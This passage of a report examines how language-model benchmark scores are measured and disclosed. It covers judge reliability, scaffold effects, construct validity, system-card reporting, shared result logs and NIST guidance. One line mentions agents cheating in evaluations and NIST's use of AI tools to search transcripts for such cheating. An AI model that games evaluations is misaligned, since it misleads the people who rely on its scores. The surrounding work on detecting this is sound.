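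This doesn't mean that the improvements are false, only that another judge might not have found them. The limit is also somewhat pessimistic, because the nine judges include an older model and one that Anand chose for its weakness. Leaving out these two and a duplicate greatly changed the results for reliability, defined as

reliability = model variance / (model variance + error variance)

Here the model variance is the variance between the 42 systems. With one judge and unlimited MT-Bench questions, reliability could reach at most 0.60 for the full group of judges and 0.80 for the six current ones. With 30 items, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 25 to 5.

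Better instructions helped about as much. Anand kept the questions, systems and judges the same but replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers, which reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

Asking judges which of two answers is better raised the maximum reliability to 0.99, although this test had only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators still have to show each pair in both orders. Even then, the smallest detectable difference was 19 percentage points with 30 items and 10 with 500. Reliability can be high while small differences remain undetectable, because a wider spread in quality among the systems raises reliability but doesn't change the smallest detectable difference.

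Messing estimated from 22,198 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that the model × scaffold component has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. By the formula above, a comparison that uses one scaffold can't detect a gap between models smaller than about 9.7 points if the claim is meant to hold for other scaffolds. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's wider intervals separate none.

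Adding data can make an ordinary confidence interval less trustworthy. The interval narrows around the result for one judge and one prompt, which may differ from the average over all judges and prompts. In Messing's simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, 95 percent confidence intervals based on 2,000 comparisons contained this average only 78 percent of the time.

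None of these calculations measures whether the judges are right. On a set of summaries that experts had also marked, Anand raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96 by adding items and judges, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated judges, and it did not show up in the reliability figures because every judge shared it.

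### Whether different benchmarks measure different abilities

Suppose a group of models takes two mathematics tests and a reading test. If the tests measure what their names suggest, scores on the two mathematics tests should correlate highly with each other (convergent validity) and less with scores on the reading test (discriminant validity). If all three correlations are 0.95, the tests may all be measuring one general ability. Factor collapse is the same problem within a single rubric.

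The cybersecurity audit found weak convergent validity for two pairs of tasks. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both include tasks in which models rate the severity of vulnerabilities and identify who was behind an attack. Berriche and colleagues compared the two benchmarks' model rankings on each task using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attackers, which means the benchmarks put about 65 and 62 percent of model pairs in the same order, compared with about half for unrelated rankings.

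Scoring rules probably explain part of this. For severity, one benchmark's extractor takes the last rating anywhere in the response, while the other's reads only the final line. When the researchers applied both rules to the same CTI-Bench outputs, the rules disagreed in 30 percent of the cases where at least one found a rating. Across all 23 tasks, though, model rankings tended to be more alike on tasks with similar content, with a correlation of 0.52.

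To test whether the tasks measure different things, the researchers used principal component analysis to look for a few combined variables that account for most of the variation in the scores. The first component accounted for 95.25 percent of the variation. They concluded that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single dimension.

A large first component could instead mean that the same tasks were hard for every model, if the analysis followed the layout the researchers describe. Their table has tasks as rows and models as columns, and they standardised the columns. Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 30 percent on three tasks and model B scores 88, 62 and 29. In this layout, the first component accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation, although A leads on two tasks and B on the other. An analysis with tasks as the columns would test the researchers' conclusion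 more directly.

Ten models are also too few to work out how many abilities 23 tasks measure. If two tasks have a correlation of 0.5 across ten models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. For unrelated rankings of ten models, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so values of 0.29 and 0.24 could be chance. The models also aren't fully independent, since at least four belong to the Llama family. Ten models are enough to show that a pipeline change can reorder those models, but too few to establish that cybersecurity is one ability or that two tasks with the same name measure different abilities.

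A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if the models vary widely in size. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores on unrelated tests rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that both common ways of estimating abilities from benchmark scores are flawed. Latent factor models, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test results, leave out model size, so their main factor often reflects size. Methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, leave out measurement error and fit the benchmarks too closely.

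A simple calculation shows how much size can matter. Suppose that scores on a mathematics test and a reading test each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size, and 0.85 with each other. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the two tests is

(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.21

The tests look almost interchangeable across all models but have little in common once size is held constant.

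Kearns combines latent factor models and scaling laws in a "structured capabilities" model. A model's size helps to predict each of its abilities, which then predict its benchmark scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, this method removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also fitted the data better than a latent factor model, after accounting for complexity, and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method.

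Controlling for model size doesn't rule out a general ability, because larger models may truly be better at both mathematics and reading. The method also requires each model's size, which many companies don't disclose. A convincing test on the cybersecurity benchmarks would need many more models, including several of similar size. They would all have to be run with the same pipeline, so that a faulty stop sequence isn't mistaken for a missing ability.

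## How gaps are reported

Readers can allow for an unusual prompt or a faulty extractor only if the evaluator publishes the details. Benchmark papers, model announcements and leaderboards often leave them out.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues checked their 445 benchmark papers for several basic practices.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark should measure | 78.2% |
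| Presents evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares it with benchmarks of similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions cover contested concepts such as harmlessness, so only about 41 percent of the papers have a definition that most researchers would accept. The evidence of validity includes cases where authors only suggest that their design captures what users want. In 84 percent of the papers, readers get no help in judging whether a small lead is more than chance.

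All these percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52). The review also stops at 2024, so it may not describe newer benchmarks.

### What developers disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into one database and checked whether each result came with the settings needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, the only required settings were the temperature and the maximum output length. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

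For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database had results from both the developer and an independent evaluator. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the independent entries contained 16.6 percent of them on average.

These figures describe the database, not everything that developers publish. A setting in a footnote counts as missing if nobody has copied it into the record. The same problem affects the study's finding that the median benchmark has 10.7 percent of the recommended documentation, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card for the database to draw on.

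Some developers do publish important settings. Anthropic described its tests of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, in a system card, which is a developer's technical report on a release. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), the model's coding scores are averages of five trials at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling, unless otherwise noted. Anthropic took rival models' scores from their developers' reports rather than rerunning the models.

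On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, while Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 88.0. The system card also explains this gap. In 20.9 percent of trials, Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. In the comparison by R&D World (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Fable 5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 therefore reflects differences between setups as well as models.

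Evaluators need a rule for whether a task counts as solved when another model takes over, and that rule can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. Vals AI's independent leaderboard page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5's successor scored 85.02 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two other Claude models as substitutes. The score would be 79.03 percent if tasks with a substitute counted as failures. According to a note on the page, 23 of the 267 tasks used a substitute, and the two scores imply that 16 of those 23 passed.

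OpenAI chose a different rule for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reporting scores as "the maximum at any effort", with further caveats in footnotes (Fortune, 2026). This rule can inflate a score, as can choosing the best of several prompts. For example, if a model performs equally well at five effort levels, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the five will be about 1.7 points above the true score on average.

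OpenAI also states that Astra's 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, came from a version without production safeguards. That is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but the score doesn't measure the product customers use. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI reports 99.9 percent, while noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites 63 percent from the benchmark's own testers. Both scores could be accurate under different test conditions, and readers would need to know those conditions to interpret either score.

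Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that Astra's system card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. To reproduce a score from either company, a reader would need the exact prompt, the scaffold, the extractor, any model judge, the effort level and the number of runs.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish dated corrections. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the reported effort level for its best Vending-Bench result from "max" to "high", according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified in the card's change log which alignment tests it had built after training the model. Without such logs, someone who had copied the earlier description would have no way of knowing it was out of date.

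### Shared records and logs

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a standard file format for evaluation results and maintain a public collection of them. Each record has up to five parts: who ran the evaluation, which model they tested and how they reached it, the run settings, the results, and optionally the individual prompts and outputs. This simplified record for an invented model shows the first four:

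```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "model_info": {
    "name": "example-lab/model-k",
    "inference_platform": "example-host"
  },
  "generation_config": {
    "temperature": 0,
    "max_tokens": 1024
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false},
    "score": 0.81
  }]
}
```

The same metric name can refer to different calculations. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is 5.47 for Llama-2-7B when the calculation divides by the number of tokens and 8.79 when it divides by the number of words, even though the model's predictions are the same. If a record states the calculation, readers can tell that the two numbers aren't comparable.

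By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results in 31 original formats. Programs automatically convert the output of three widely used evaluation libraries to the collection's format, but they can't add details that the original evaluator never published. Averaged over the 31 original formats, only 23 percent of records include the temperature and 27 percent include the platform that ran the model.

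The collection keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 percent on MMLU in one evaluation and 48.8 percent in another because the two used different software. Maintainers handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions, not by overwriting accepted records.

Logs of individual answers can show why two scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared each answer's score with the official record. On one reasoning benchmark, the official outputs of the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced text and earned a low but positive score. On another benchmark, the two runs had the same instructions but used different questions. Readers couldn't have found either problem from the total scores.

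*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how NIST's AI centre has also used AI tools to search agents' transcripts for cheating and fix the cases it found in its own evaluations.

### Official guidance

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and divides it into choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In early December, NIST's list of updates still included no final version.

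*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to also recommend reporting how much the result on each task varies between runs. Two agents can both solve 70 percent of tasks, but one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails unpredictably. The first is easier to deploy safely because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

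The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more specific advice in July 2026. It recommends recording the model version, provider, exact version of the evaluation code, prompt templates and scoring settings along with the logs. It also recommends checking automatic graders against human marks on a representative sample. If evaluators adjust the prompt or settings to improve a score, it advises them to do so on separate questions and record what they tried and discarded.

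This guidance covers most of what a reader needs, but it is written for outside evaluators, not the developers whose announcements get the most attention. It also leaves problems specific to agent evaluations, such as scaffold design, to other documents.

### What a reader needs to reconstruct a score

The table lists the details that would let a reader reconstruct a score, with the kind of error that each would expose.

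| Detail | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, including any worked examples | A wording or format that suits one model |
| Model version, provider and effort level | A faulty host, or a comparison between different effort levels |
| Sampling settings, output limit and stop sequence | Answers that end too early |
| Scaffold version and limits on time, memory and network access | Crashes, timeouts and copied solutions |
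| Extractor version, share of unreadable answers and how they count | Correct answers that the extractor missed |
| Share of runs that the grader never checked | Zeros that don't reflect the model's work |
| Version of the answer key, test suite or rubric | Comparisons between scores under different criteria |
| Judge's name, version and prompt | A judge that favours its own or a related model's answers |
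| Judge's agreement with experts | Marks that are consistently too high or too low |
| Number of runs, how they combine, and a margin of error | A lead that could be chance |
| Setups that the evaluator tried and discarded | A high score that comes from picking the best of many |
| Scores before and after any re-grading | A correction that helps some models more than others |

Saved outputs are the most useful addition to this list, because readers can use them to test an answer extractor or a judge. Berriche and colleagues built evaluation software that saves the raw outputs together with the extracted answers, individual scores, settings and share of invalid responses. They recommend that benchmarks come with an official evaluation program, so that evaluators don't have to reconstruct the evaluation from a description.

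### One score, reported two ways

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on an invented benchmark of medical questions. A typical announcement might be:

> Model K scores 81.0 percent, ahead of Model L at 79.5 percent.

A fuller report of the same result could be:

> Model K scored 81.0 percent and Model L scored 79.5 percent, averaged over five runs of 400 questions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is −1.9 to +4.9 points. Both models used the prompt in the public log, maximum effort, default sampling, a limit of 32,000 tokens and no tools. We tried no other setups. Version 1.3 of our extractor couldn't read 4 percent of K's answers and 10 percent of L's. We counted these as wrong. Leaving them out would raise K's score to 84.4 percent and L's to 88.3 percent. Judge J graded every readable answer with version 2 of the rubric. It agreed with two physicians on 94 percent of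 a random sample of 200 answers. Under version 1, K scored 80.6 percent and L scored 77.4 percent. The log contains the model versions, all outputs and all verdicts.

The short version suggests that K is better, but the longer one shows that K's lead could be due to chance, that L leads if unreadable answers are excluded, and that the change of rubric raised L's score more than K's. A reader who cares only about medical knowledge would want to look at L's unreadable answers before choosing between K and L. The confidence interval doesn't account for how the scores might change with a different prompt or judge.

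### Objections to fuller disclosure

Software can automatically save most of the details in the table, since they already exist when the evaluation runs. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that they have to fill in by hand. Losing these details can cost more than saving them. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Repeated runs and expert marks are expensive, so a reasonable compromise is to publish settings and failure rates with every score, and to pay for extra runs and expert marks when a decision depends on a small difference.

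The risk of leaking test questions is more serious. A full log contains the questions and often the answers, which developers may later include in training data or agents may find online. NIST began a testing programme in 2026 that hides its test data from models before the test, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Evaluators with private questions can still publish the extractor, failure rates and judge agreement, but outsiders can't check the individual marks. For example, the cybersecurity benchmark SecBench reportedly has 47,910 questions, but outsiders can inspect only the 3,000 that have been released, about 6 percent. An independent auditor with the complete log could check the marks without making the questions public.

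Commercial secrecy is a reason to withhold some details, such as the code of a scaffold that a company sells, but a poor reason to withhold the number of runs or the share of unreadable answers, which reveal little that a competitor could use. Governments also keep criteria secret. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but didn't release the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Secrecy may be justified for tests of dangerous abilities, but it leaves the public with no stated criteria to compare with the results.

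The last objection is that nobody will check what evaluators disclose. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. The validation software for *Every Eval Ever* checks that a record has the required fields in the right form, but it can't verify that the recorded temperature is the one the evaluator used.

Checks are still valuable when they happen. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't allow for sampling error. If the logs are public, a single reader can be enough to prompt a change, as when Liu's audit led the HAL maintainers to add warnings to their leaderboard.
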